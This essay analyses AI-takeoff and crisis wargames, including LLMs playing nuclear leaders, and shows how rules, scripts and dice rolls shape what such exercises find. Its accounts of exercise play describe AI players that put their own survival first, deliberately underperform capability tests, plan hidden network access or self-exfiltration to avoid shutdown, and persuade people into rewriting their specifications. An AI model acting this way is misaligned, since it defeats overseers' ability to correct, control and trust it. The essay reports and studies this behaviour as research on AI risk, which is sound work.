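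The rules encourage companies to race but do not force them to. Companies need talent to advance, advances attract more talent, and the designers intended companies to run ahead of governments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a race between the companies almost always develops when all research is public. In some runs, however, players paused development before the most advanced AI. The designers say these runs frequently ended better, though they suspect that such caution is less realistic.

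The best evidence about racing comes from teams' decisions to deploy. In almost all the runs, the facilitator explicitly offered a team about to deploy radically transformative AI the chance to delay over safety concerns, and no team accepted. Many of these players knew about the risks of AI and had discussed safety earlier in the run. Because they could have delayed, the result reflects their choices as well as the rules.

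The timing may still have influenced the teams. They often reached this kind of AI on the final turn, when waiting could mean giving up victory and there was no later turn in which caution might help them. The developers could test this by adding two turns after the deployment decision, or by giving a team that delays the same chance of winning as one that deploys. If teams still refused to wait, neither the ending nor the scoring would explain their choice well.

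### When a built-in assumption turns out to be right

The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI improve faster in the game than their own median estimate because they wanted players to leave thinking that progress might be quicker than they had expected. The short timeline also kept the world's politics familiar. Avin and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that experts disagreed about the timing, and they told players about the bias toward fast progress in every debrief.

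By 2024 the sped-up schedule had turned out to be more accurate than the designers' real expectations. It would be natural to say that the exercise had predicted rapid progress, but the runs provided no evidence for it. Progress was fast in every run because the technology tree made it fast, and it would have been equally fast if real AI research had stalled in 2021. In terms of probability,

P(fast progress in the run | fast progress in reality) = P(fast progress in the run | slow progress in reality) = 1

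The ratio of these two probabilities shows how much a run should change anyone's mind about the real pace. Here it is 1, so someone who thought fast progress had a 20 percent chance before playing should still think so after 43 runs. The evidence for fast progress came from actual AI systems. The schedule's success is not evidence that the designers forecast well either, because they had chosen a pace they considered too fast.

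A correct assumption is still valuable because it makes the players' conditions more realistic. If AI does advance as quickly as an exercise assumes, the way a government team copes with constant surprises is more relevant than it would be under a slower schedule. But because the exercise assumes that speed, its findings are only about how the players reacted to it.

Even assumptions that nobody disputes can shape what an exercise finds. Intelligence Rising holds an American presidential election every second turn. The facilitator considers factors such as unemployment and foreign interference, then settles the result with dice. The game has no equivalent for China, and its developers report that elections disrupt American strategy while China behaves more consistently. The rule is accurate, since the United States elects a president every four years, but it also guarantees that only the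 American government can lose its leader at regular intervals. How much a change of president disrupts policy depends on the players, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American participants struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

### Deadlines and accidents in a nuclear crisis

In one experiment, AI players behaved very differently between versions of an exercise that had different rules about time. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six times and each model played itself once, giving 21 runs.

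Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement, from a ladder of 30 options ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne gave each option a number, with 0 for returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions and 1,000 for full nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Both moves took effect at the same time. In general, the side with the more aggressive move gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the run.

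Nine runs were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side that held more territory won. The results, leaving out the runs in which a model played itself, were very different:

| Model | Open-ended runs | Runs with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
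| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

GPT-5.2's median peak escalation, meaning the most aggressive action it reached in each run, rose from 175 in open-ended runs to 900 in runs with a deadline. A score of 175 corresponds to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 lies between threatening to destroy major cities and giving a final warning before doing so. Claude's median stayed at about 850 in both conditions. In open-ended runs, GPT-5.2 was predictable and restrained, and its opponents took advantage of this. Under a deadline, it escalated sharply, sometimes in the last turn or two, against opponents that had come to predict restraint.

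GPT-5.2's reversal is unlikely to be luck. If deadlines made no difference, all six of its wins would fall among the eight deadline runs only about 3 percent of the time (28 in 924). Its record against Claude alone went from 0–3 in open-ended runs to 3–0 in deadline runs, so the change in its opponents doesn't fully explain the reversal, although it faced Claude in three of its four open-ended runs and only three of its eight deadline runs.

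It is harder to say that the deadline itself was responsible, because Payne did not play the same scenario with and without one. Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadlines therefore cannot be completely separated from those of the scenarios. In one deadline scenario, each side was told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, leaders were warned that defeat could mean their execution. Either message could encourage escalation without a time limit.

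Payne replies that each model behaved consistently across scenarios, which suggests a response to time pressure. The mildest deadline scenario, a dispute over mineral deposits, offers some support for this. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons there and won both of its runs. But this scenario also told the players that whoever held more territory after 15 turns would take everything, so it combined a deadline with a rule about winning. Playing each scenario with and without a deadline would settle much of the question, and would be inexpensive with AI players.

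A different rule produced the most alarming result. Whenever a model chose a move at or above the level of nuclear signalling, there was a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance of an accident that made the move one to three steps worse. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning (950) in one run and a campaign of several tactical strikes (725) in another, and accidents turned both into full nuclear war (1,000). Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once. Counting outcomes rather than decisions would therefore make GPT-5.2, instead of Gemini, look like the most dangerous of the three models.

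Payne reports this distinction clearly and treats it as a sign that GPT-5.2 kept some reservations even under extreme pressure. Including accidents is also reasonable, because real crises have them, but the rule only lets accidents make a move more severe. In reality, an order may fail to arrive or a missile may fail to launch. If accidents could also have weakened moves, the same decisions would have produced fewer catastrophes.

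None of the models ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Payne calls this finding "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", and suggests that the models' training may discourage capitulation, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. The scoring rules may also help explain it. A side that conceded would normally lose territory to an opponent that did not, and the victory conditions gave no credit for ending the crisis or saving lives. A human player who understood those conditions might also have refused to concede.

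In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) tried a looser design. Their AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute, set their own aims and described their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then gave that side an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

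League and Dawson suggest that an exercise's goals may cause escalation that other researchers have attributed to the models. They present this as a hypothesis because they ran each version only a few times. Their exercise also differed from Payne's in both its free-form moves and its self-chosen goals, so comparing the two studies cannot show which difference mattered. They propose varying both features with one model and one scenario, which would take a few hundred runs. If goals are responsible, escalation should rise whenever the rules supply an objective, whether or not players choose their moves from a menu.

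### The bias toward action

A menu of options or a goal can make a crisis worse without mentioning violence. Exercises of all kinds encourage players to act. League and Dawson say that games give players "a strong bias toward action that runs contrary to reality".

Real governments often wait, and sometimes waiting is the most important thing they do. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers had agreed that if an American reconnaissance plane was shot down over Cuba, the United States would attack the missile site responsible. On 27 October 1962 a missile brought down a plane and killed its pilot. Kennedy held back, and the next day the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. They use his case to show how much can depend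 on chance and individuals, but it also shows someone avoiding disaster by declining to escalate.

An exercise gives players few reasons to wait. Someone who has set aside an afternoon to play a president wants to make decisions. The turn sheet has spaces for two actions, and leaving them blank feels like a waste. Waiting is also less useful than in reality, where it gives intelligence agencies time to check a report and rivals time to reconsider. In an exercise, new information arrives only if the organisers have prepared it or the adjudicator thinks of it. A team that waits may start the next turn knowing no more than before, while its rivals have used their actions to get ahead.

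Payne's ladder had no option to hold a position and wait. The option closest to neutral was to pull all forces back to their pre-crisis positions, which would be a substantial retreat for a side that had already advanced. The models chose this option 45 times, in 6.9 percent of their moves.

The bias matters more when turns are short. A turn in Intelligence Rising covers two years, and any government will do more than two things about AI in that time, so two actions are not excessive. Over a month, or during a crisis that lasts a few days, the most realistic response may be to ask for more information. Turns in the AI Futures Project's exercise last one to three months, so its players have more need of an option to wait.

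The bias makes reports of attacks less convincing, such as the finding that the losing side in an AI race uses force to stop the winner. A real leader in that position could wait a few weeks to find out whether the rival's system works as well as feared. But the bias cannot explain why government players were slow to regulate AI. If people who came to make decisions still reacted too late, real officials might be even slower. The limit of two actions a turn also delays players' responses, though, and nobody has measured by how much.

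Organisers could estimate the size of the bias by running the same scenario with similar players and adding a useful option to wait in half the runs. A team that chose to wait would receive a better intelligence report in the next turn, for example on whether a rival was really about to deploy its AI. If the losing side attacked in eight out of ten runs without the option and in three out of ten with it, most of the attacks in the runs without it would have happened because the rules gave players no useful alternative to fighting.

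## How exercises decide what the AI wants and can do

The most powerful actor in a takeoff exercise is usually a superintelligent AI. None exists yet, so nobody can check the rules for what it wants and can do, whereas rules for a president can be checked against what presidents have done. Military designers face a milder version of this problem when they guess how a new weapon will perform. It is milder because a weapon has no aims of its own, and the enemy general who decides how to use it is human, so another officer can play that general fairly realistically.

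Organisers can write the AI's behaviour into the scenario, as RAND did in Robot Insurgency. The rogue AI's cyberattack was scripted, so Smith and colleagues could study how players reacted to it but not how an AI would have responded to their countermeasures. Organisers can also roll dice for the AI's goals or abilities, or ask a person to play it and improvise. The AI Futures Project's exercise combines all three methods, using a forecast to set the AI's abilities, dice to set its goals, and a player to decide what it does.

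### The AI Futures Project's exercise

Play begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story. The AI Futures Project says the exercise lasts four hours, though a commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* who had taken part remembered more than six. In the run that Adler joined, about a dozen people played around a conference table. Their roles included the US President, a chief of staff and a single representative for everyone working on AI safety. Each round lasted half an hour.

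Adler's dice roll produced an AI that wished nobody harm but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose. In a later run, the AI player drew from a set of possible goals, each with an assigned probability. Some goals were aligned with what people intended, some were misaligned, and some were mixtures.

One of the goals drawn in that later run was to follow the developer's specification, a document that sets out how an AI should behave. The players used OpenAI's published specification. The AI player gave first priority to principles such as human rights and second to the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever deploys the AI. Using a public document was a good idea because outsiders can read it and judge whether the player interpreted it sensibly.

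Outsiders can check much less about the rest of the exercise, because the AI Futures Project does not appear to have published its rules. Its website describes the opening situation and the usual endings, and anyone who wants to host a session fills in a form. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the project advertised for a developer to build a version for the general public. One reader asked for a description of the exercise, complaining that the website had "precious little mechanical information".

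Some groups have made up their own rules. Parzival's *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)* invited people in Munich to a version in which each ten-minute turn represented one month. The roles included Xi Jinping, The New York Times and a decentralised ecosystem of AI agents. These rule differences could lead to different results in Munich than in the project's own runs. The most important missing detail is the odds on the roll for the AI's goals, since these can largely determine how often a run ends well.

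### The alignment roll

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, took part in a run at a conference in November 2024. Mowshowitz played OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, until a die roll transferred control of a merged American AI project from Altman to Elon Musk, and then played Musk. The company gave its alignment researchers roughly what they asked for. When it tried to take their concerns to the President, the player in that role was busy with geopolitics. The players eventually agreed on a pause, but it was too loose to work.

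Humanity did well anyway, because the opening roll had given the AIs goals very close to true morality. Mowshowitz thought that the run would have ended badly with misaligned AIs, and that such AIs would presumably have prevented a stricter pause. Judged only by its ending, this run was a success for the human players, although by Mowshowitz's account their decisions would have led to disaster after a more likely roll.

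A simple calculation shows how much the odds on this roll can matter. Suppose the AI is aligned with probability p, and that good endings follow in 80 percent of aligned runs and 10 percent of misaligned ones. The overall share of good endings is

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)

Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the share of runs that end well from 24 to 66 percent, even though the players are equally skilful and make the same choices in the same circumstances. Organisers who think alignment is hard might choose 0.2 and report that a takeoff usually ends in catastrophe, while more optimistic organisers might choose 0.8 and report that humanity usually copes. Most of the difference between their reports would come from their choice of p.

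Organisers should therefore report results for aligned and misaligned AIs separately. A reader who knows the 80 and 10 percent figures, and who thinks alignment is as likely as not, can work out an overall figure of 45 percent. A reader given only a combined percentage can't adjust it to their own estimate of how likely alignment is. Separate results also draw attention to the misaligned runs that ended well, which are worth studying to learn how people might recover from a bad start.

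The project's defenders could argue that drawing the AI's goals at random is more honest than fixing them. If the AI were misaligned in every run, players who had heard about earlier runs would expect betrayal and try to shut it down at once. A secret draw leaves them as unsure as real officials would be. It also prevents a facilitator from picking the goals that make the best story.

These are good reasons to prefer a draw to a fixed goal, but somebody still has to choose the odds. A die with five misaligned faces and one aligned face makes an exercise pessimistic, and players who see only one roll may not notice. Publishing the odds would let readers correct for this.

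Instead of drawing the AI's alignment at random, organisers could decide in advance that it will be aligned in half the runs, and still tell only the AI player whether it is aligned in a given run. If p, the chance that the AI is aligned, is 0.2, a random draw gives about six aligned runs in thirty. If five of those six ended well, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of good endings with an aligned AI would run from about 36 percent to almost 100. If twelve of fifteen aligned runs ended well, the interval would be about 52 to 96 percent. Readers could then weight the results from each half by their own estimate of p.

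### A cautious America and a cautious China

Thomas Kwa, an AI researcher, played in two of the project's runs with different set-ups. The first resembled the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this plan rather than predicting it. In this run, the US government was more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily.

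In the second set-up, China's leaders were the competent and worried ones, and they considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The players representing AI companies, Europe and the safety community acted as they expected their real counterparts to act, and this time the AIs won easily.

Kwa attributed the difference to bargaining power. In the first run, if talks failed, the United States could still try to win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover, so China was willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second run, China had less computing power and less influence abroad, and it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that did not care about the risk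 of an AI takeover.

Two runs are weak evidence that the set-up caused the difference. The players were different, and Kwa did not report which goals the AI had in the first run. If the set-up made no difference and the humans had an even chance of winning each run, they would win the first and lose the second 25 percent of the time. If a cautious America raised their chance to 90 percent and a cautious China lowered it to 10 percent, this pair of results would occur 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The results favour the explanation that the set-up mattered by only about three to one, before allowing for any difference in the AI's goals.

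The bargaining argument is more useful than the score because readers can check it against facts outside the exercise, such as how much computing power each country has. But the set-up partly determined the outcome. A US government that is instructed to be competent and afraid of AI will almost certainly seek a pause, so the first run is weak evidence about whether a real US government would. China's acceptance of the deal came from the players.

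The second run also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time to act. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thought China could have pushed for a deal earlier and more aggressively, and wanted to run the same set-up again. If a bolder team succeeded, that would suggest the first team lost more because of its caution than because of China's weak position.

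### Playing something smarter than the player

Adler admitted that a real superintelligence would probably have made better plans than Adler did. This makes it risky to draw conclusions from what AI players have failed to do. A reader of *AI 2027* listed moves that a misaligned AI might make if it expected its developer to shut it down, such as hiding a way back into the company's network or quietly letting a competitor steal a copy of itself. A member of the project replied that none of this had happened in the project's exercises, and that the players might have lacked imagination.

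AI players have been inventive in other ways. In one of the project's runs, all the AIs were misaligned but refused to build much more capable successors because they doubted they could control them. In another, an AI that wanted humanity to flourish stopped improving AI until people it trusted took charge of the company. In a third, the Western AI was aligned but kept announcing that it was deliberately underperforming in tests of its abilities. The other Western players, who did not know its goals, were horrified. Its player explained afterwards that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition.

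The AI's goals alone did not determine this behaviour. Another player, given the same misaligned goals, might have reasoned that a rival company's AI would build a successor anyway, and raced ahead. Differences between the people who play AIs can therefore change outcomes much as differences between adjudicators can. An organiser could measure this effect by giving several people the same goals and the same situation. If half of them went on strike and half raced ahead, a single run with one of them would be very weak evidence about misaligned AIs in general.

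A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* suggested making the AI cleverer by having an online audience play it together. In half an hour, a crowd could consider many more plans than one person could, and would probably have found some of the moves on that reader's list. But a crowd of humans still couldn't find a plan that is beyond human understanding.

The game designer who wrote the piece would control the AI's abilities through the rules instead. The AI players would begin as spectators and gain powers, such as launching cyberattacks or taking over military units, as companies trained better models. Above a certain tier they would be "virtually unstoppable". This would at least make clear what the AI is. In the test of The Endgame, some players could not tell whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or criminals misusing a powerful model. But if the rules make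 the top tier unstoppable, the AI will win every run that reaches it, and the exercise can only test whether the players prevent the AI from getting there.

In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant describes a run in Washington where an assumption about the AI's abilities decided the ending. The AI rebelled openly, and the players unplugged servers around the world. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, most players agreed that it would probably beat everyone through hacking, manipulation or some method no human would think of.

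The players inferred this defeat from a belief about what a superintelligence could achieve with very little hardware, rather than acting it out. Someone who thinks an AI needs large data centres to do anything remarkable could call the same final position a human victory. The slow shutdown is more useful evidence, provided the delay came from the players' disagreements rather than from a facilitator's estimate of how long it takes to shut down the world's servers.

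### When the AI becomes persuasive

Mowshowitz concluded that the order in which AI gains its abilities had a big effect on play, and singled out the moment when it becomes superhumanly persuasive. This ability is unusually hard to include in an exercise because the person playing the AI can argue with the person playing the President only as well as a human can. To represent anything stronger, the facilitator has to rule that the President is convinced, which takes the decision away from the player whose choices the exercise was supposed to reveal.

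In Kwa's second run, AI persuasion mattered even before it became superhuman. Once AI passed a certain level, everyone with power needed AI advisers, and the AIs used every conflict between humans to advance their own goals. Kwa also noticed that persuasion could make an obedient AI dangerous. An AI that follows its specification and accepts correction can still have its own values, and if it persuades people to rewrite the specification to match, it can pursue those values while obeying.

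When AIs become highly persuasive can change the result of an exercise, even with the same players. Suppose that two governments need five months to negotiate a pause. If AIs become highly persuasive in the seventh month, the governments can finish the treaty using their own judgement. If this happens in the second month, both delegations will spend most of the negotiation listening to AI advisers that may not want a pause. An organiser who ran only the second version might conclude that governments cannot agree on a pause.

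People who follow AI closely disagree about how persuasive it could become. Mowshowitz argues that an AI could start by imitating the best human persuaders, then add unlimited time to think, close attention to the listener's reactions, and rehearsal against simulated people. A sceptic could answer that the most successful cult leaders may be near the limit of persuasion, and that people who dislike cults would also resist a more persuasive one. But the best persuader in history is unlikely to have reached the highest level possible. Kwa was unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercise.

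Players may give up control even without being persuaded. In Mowshowitz's run, they let AIs make decisions because their rivals would do the same and pull ahead of anyone who didn't, and the AIs only had to seem helpful and aligned. This finding should interest people who doubt that superhuman persuasion is possible. Organisers could test it by telling players at the start of some runs that no AI will ever be more persuasive than a talented human. If players delegated as much in those runs as in the others, superhuman persuasion would not be the main reason.

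### One AI or millions

The people running an exercise also have to decide whether to treat millions of copies of one model as a single team or as separate AIs that each serve whoever gave them instructions. In Kwa's second run, AIs with different system prompts often came into conflict. During a power struggle at an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt.

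One reader of Kwa's account thought that even this version had too few AIs, because if most of an AI's goals come from its prompt, there should be thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate goals. An organiser replied that the run did include a great many AIs, but that a few groups owned nearly all the computing power. OpenAI's AIs, which shared almost the same prompt, grew from 20 percent of all AIs to a little over half. The five largest groups held roughly 90 percent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. Given those figures, it seems reasonable to treat the world as one to four main factions and many minor ones.

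The figures are assumptions about who owns computers, and events during a run can change them. At one point, missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. A month of Taiwan's chip production was then far larger relative to the computing power that remained, so whoever controlled Taiwan could have built up a new faction quickly.

The number of factions also affects how likely an exercise is to include an aligned AI. If each faction has a 20 percent chance of being aligned, four factions with separate alignment rolls have a 59 percent chance of including at least one aligned AI (1 − 0.8⁴). That would be encouraging if one aligned AI could expose or restrain the others. But separate rolls are hard to justify for copies of the same model, which probably share any flaw its training produced.

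More factions can also make things worse. If each is aligned with probability 0.8, the chance that at least one of four is misaligned is again 59 percent. Whether that leads to disaster depends on whether the aligned AIs can contain the misaligned one. In the Washington run, the players had unplugged every AI that might have competed with the one in hiding. A game with only one AI would have given them no such ally in the first place.

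The project's thirty or so runs cannot cover all these possibilities. Two options each for alignment, the arrival of persuasion and the number of factions make eight combinations, with fewer than four runs for each. Organisers would learn more by changing one of these assumptions across a series of runs, holding the other two fixed, and reporting the results for each version separately.

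## Starting scenarios and scripted events

Organisers decide some events before anyone plays, and how they introduce an event determines what a run can show about it. For example, a race exercise might include China's theft of an American company's best model.

If China already has the stolen model in the starting scenario, as in the AI Futures Project's exercise, players can show what they would do after a theft but not whether they would have prevented it.

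If the organisers fix a theft in advance as an inject (a scripted event), they announce it at the start of the second turn even if the American team spent the whole first turn on security. Every group faces the same event at the same moment, which makes their reactions easier to compare. However, the team's precautions achieve nothing, and players who notice this may stop taking any.

A facilitator can also choose an inject in response to play. For instance, they might announce a theft because the American team is so far ahead that the others have lost interest. The facilitator is not ruling on a move, since no Chinese player ordered the theft, but the event still depends on what the players did. This makes the results hard to interpret, because a facilitator who holds back whichever team is leading will keep most runs close.

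If the script has the stolen model escape and cause a catastrophe in the last turn whatever anyone does, the ending is not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is or what would avert it. The exercise still provides evidence through what players tried and said along the way.

When organisers guarantee a crisis, they can study responses to it but not its likelihood. If c is the probability of the crisis and r is the probability of a certain response once it happens, the probability of seeing both is

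c × r

Runs with a guaranteed crisis help estimate only r, the chance of a particular response once the crisis has happened. Suppose players retaliate against China in eight of ten runs after a cyberattack of unknown origin. A reader who thinks such an attack has a 1 percent chance of happening next year would put the chance of an attack followed by retaliation at 0.8 percent, while a reader who thinks the chance is 20 percent would put it at 16 percent. The ten runs are consistent with both estimates because the scenario guarantees the attack in every run.

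Even the estimate of r depends on how the crisis began. Real officials would reach the crisis after months of warnings, quarrels and unfinished negotiations, while players have only just heard about it.

### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001, former senior American officials met at Andrews Air Force Base to play the National Security Council during a smallpox attack. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the President. *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), the organisers' final script, contains most of what the players read and heard. The story began in December 2002, with Iraqi troops near the Kuwaiti border and 20 confirmed smallpox cases in Oklahoma City. At the council's second meeting, set six days later, there were 2,000 cases in 15 states. By the third, a week after that, there were more than 15,000 cases and the vaccine had run out.

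The size of the catastrophe depended mainly on how many people each patient infected. Tara O'Toole, one of the designers, played a health official and told the council that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others. According to Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*, the exercise itself assumed 10, and projected as many as three million infections and one million deaths. Three million is what 3,000 initial infections lead to after three rounds of tenfold spread. With lower rates, the same attack produces a much smaller epidemic:

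| People infected by each patient | New cases, first round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 75,000 | 375,000 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

J. Michael Lane, who had directed the smallpox eradication programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told Scientific American that patients rarely infected more than two or three people. They became infectious only once they had symptoms, and by then most felt too ill to leave their beds. Lane also called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that the authorities would fail to isolate the sick. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001), a study led by CDC researchers and published a few months after the exercise, assumed three infections per patient.

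The organisers' figure of ten is a defensible worst case for the first round, before doctors recognise the disease. *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* cites estimates between 4.52 and 10.1 for the basic reproduction number, which is how many people one patient infects when everyone is susceptible and nobody intervenes. Lane was describing real outbreaks, in which many people had been vaccinated and health workers isolated patients. Nobody knows how fast smallpox would spread in a rich country today, as *What was the primary mode of smallpox transmission?* acknowledges, partly because many modern buildings recirculate their air. But ten is much harder to defend for the later rounds, which account for nearly all of the three million cases, because by then the country would be isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts.

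*Shining Light on Dark Winter*, the organisers' own analysis, says the organisers worked the players' decisions into the scenario where they could. But the script shows how little a decision could change. At the first meeting, staff offered the council three plans for distributing 12 million doses of vaccine, and the most sparing would have left 8.9 million in reserve. At the second meeting, the council learned that officials had at first given vaccine only to patients' contacts, essential workers and the military, much as the sparing plan proposed. Political pressure had then led officials to release another nine million doses to the states. Only 1.25 million remained, slightly less than the 1.4 million that the most generous plan would have left.

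Several of the published findings of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* restate the script. They include that American health care has no spare capacity for a sudden rush of patients, that an attack could cause civil disorder, and that conflicts between levels of government could hamper the response. The players had been told about the lack of capacity in a briefing on the opening evening. They also learned of riots at vaccination sites from news summaries and heard a statement from a fictional governor of Texas who was closing the border with Oklahoma. Some of this was also true outside the exercise, including the shortage of vaccine, but the exercise only drew attention to these problems and did not discover them. The players' arguments about quarantine and civil liberties are better evidence, because the organisers raised those questions without deciding the answers.

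Dark Winter reached powerful people. Nunn told a House hearing in July 2001 that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes soon after the 11 September attacks and asked for a briefing, according to Pitt Med, a University of Pittsburgh magazine. Scientific American reported that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had referred to the exercise several times. The Congressional Research Service's *Smallpox Vaccine Stockpile and Vaccination Policy* records that in December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 troops and other personnel, and up to 500,000 civilian health workers who volunteered.

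It is harder to show that the exercise changed this policy. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) notes that in June 2002 the government's vaccine advisers had favoured a much smaller programme, which their chair put at up to 20,000 people, while Cheney reportedly preferred widespread vaccination. Cheney's preference does not establish that Dark Winter persuaded him. The Institute found little information about how the most senior officials reached their decision, and those officials had other reasons for concern, including the anthrax letters of 2001 and reports that Iraq possessed the virus.

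### Millennium Challenge 2002

Dark Winter's organisers fixed the course of an epidemic, but the organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002 went further and stopped an opponent from winning. US Joint Forces Command held the exercise in July and August 2002 to test new ways of planning and commanding a war. It cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with real troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red force, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf.

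Van Riper, who commanded Red, sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side, Blue, could not intercept them. When Blue issued an ultimatum, Red struck first with cruise missiles and small boats and sank 16 American warships in the simulation. The organisers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. By Van Riper's account, they then told Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, forbade it to fire on aircraft bringing in troops, and made it reveal where some of its units were. Van Riper stopped commanding Red and complained publicly that the organisers had scripted the exercise to make Blue win. He worried most that the armed forces would rely on ideas that no real opponent had tested.

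General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the restart. He argued that reviving Blue's forces would allow thirteen more days of experiment, when they would otherwise sit idle after being killed on the first day. The command also wanted to learn things that did not depend on who won, such as whether a new kind of headquarters could share information quickly and whether troops could carry out a landing they had spent months preparing. Other officers said they had limited Red only so that these parts of the event could go ahead.

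The organisers had good reason to restore the fleet, as Japan's organisers did when they returned the Kaga to play in their Midway rehearsal. But Blue's later victory was not evidence that the new methods would defeat an enemy. Joint Forces Command conceded in its final report that the organisers restricted Red until "the end state was scripted", and that this ensured Blue's victory.

The organisers could have had both a fair test and a rehearsal by treating the restart as a second exercise. The first would have had a clear result, the loss of 16 ships to an opponent who could act freely. The organisers could then have used the rehearsal to report on communications and logistics, without drawing conclusions about who would win. The organisers of an AI exercise could do the same after a surprise attack that would otherwise end play in the first turn.

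### RAND's Day After AGI series

The players in RAND's series act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council, and discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared. They face no opponent who could change the scripted events. In the second turn, the crisis develops further and usually worsens.

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and public utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. This event is scripted, so the agents spread even if the players shut down every robot in the country in the first turn.

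Smith and colleagues report that, besides needing to identify the attacker, players in all four runs wanted ways to counterattack a rogue AI, backups for critical infrastructure, and a channel to China that the two governments had set up before any crisis. The players also wanted to understand the AI's motives, because it never communicated with them.

Some of these findings follow closely from the material players were given. In RAND's outline of the first turn, the US government is already considering shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents. Players attempted a shutdown in all four runs, but this shows little more than that they accepted the suggestion. Planners can learn more from the players' doubts that the government could carry out a shutdown on that scale, and from their questions about how to switch off only the riskiest machines.

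The method of analysis also made it almost certain that the researchers would find the United States short of capabilities. They set out to learn which capabilities and plans players wished they had, and notetakers recorded both stated and implied wishes. Almost any group facing a rogue AI would have produced a list of missing capabilities, so the general finding adds little, though the particular items may still be useful.

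All four groups received nearly the same script, so points that came up in only some runs are less likely to have come from it. In one run, players realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks they needed to coordinate any response. In two runs, possibly including that one, players discussed how to guide the public and disagreed about whether citizens should destroy dangerous machines themselves. A planner might learn more from the one group that thought of the networks than from the request for better analysis that all four groups made.

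*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the second scenario, a race that begins with intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, an American company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support. Players wanted ways to check both claims. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and discussed giving companies access to sensitive government data.

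After a rival's huge programme and then a domestic company's request for help, government support is an obvious response. If the company had instead reported that its model was deceiving its testers, the same players might have asked for inspections before subsidies. The six runs are therefore weak evidence that officials would generally favour support.

The exercises are better evidence about what divides officials. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Since players with the same briefing gave opposite advice, the script alone cannot explain the split. Their advice also depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who expected AGI to give a lasting advantage to the first country to build it wanted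 to act faster, even if this meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

The choice of crisis can also affect which precautions players put first. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning, which is sensible when a virus is already spreading. They might have put controls on suppliers first if the script had begun with police catching a terrorist ordering the ingredients.

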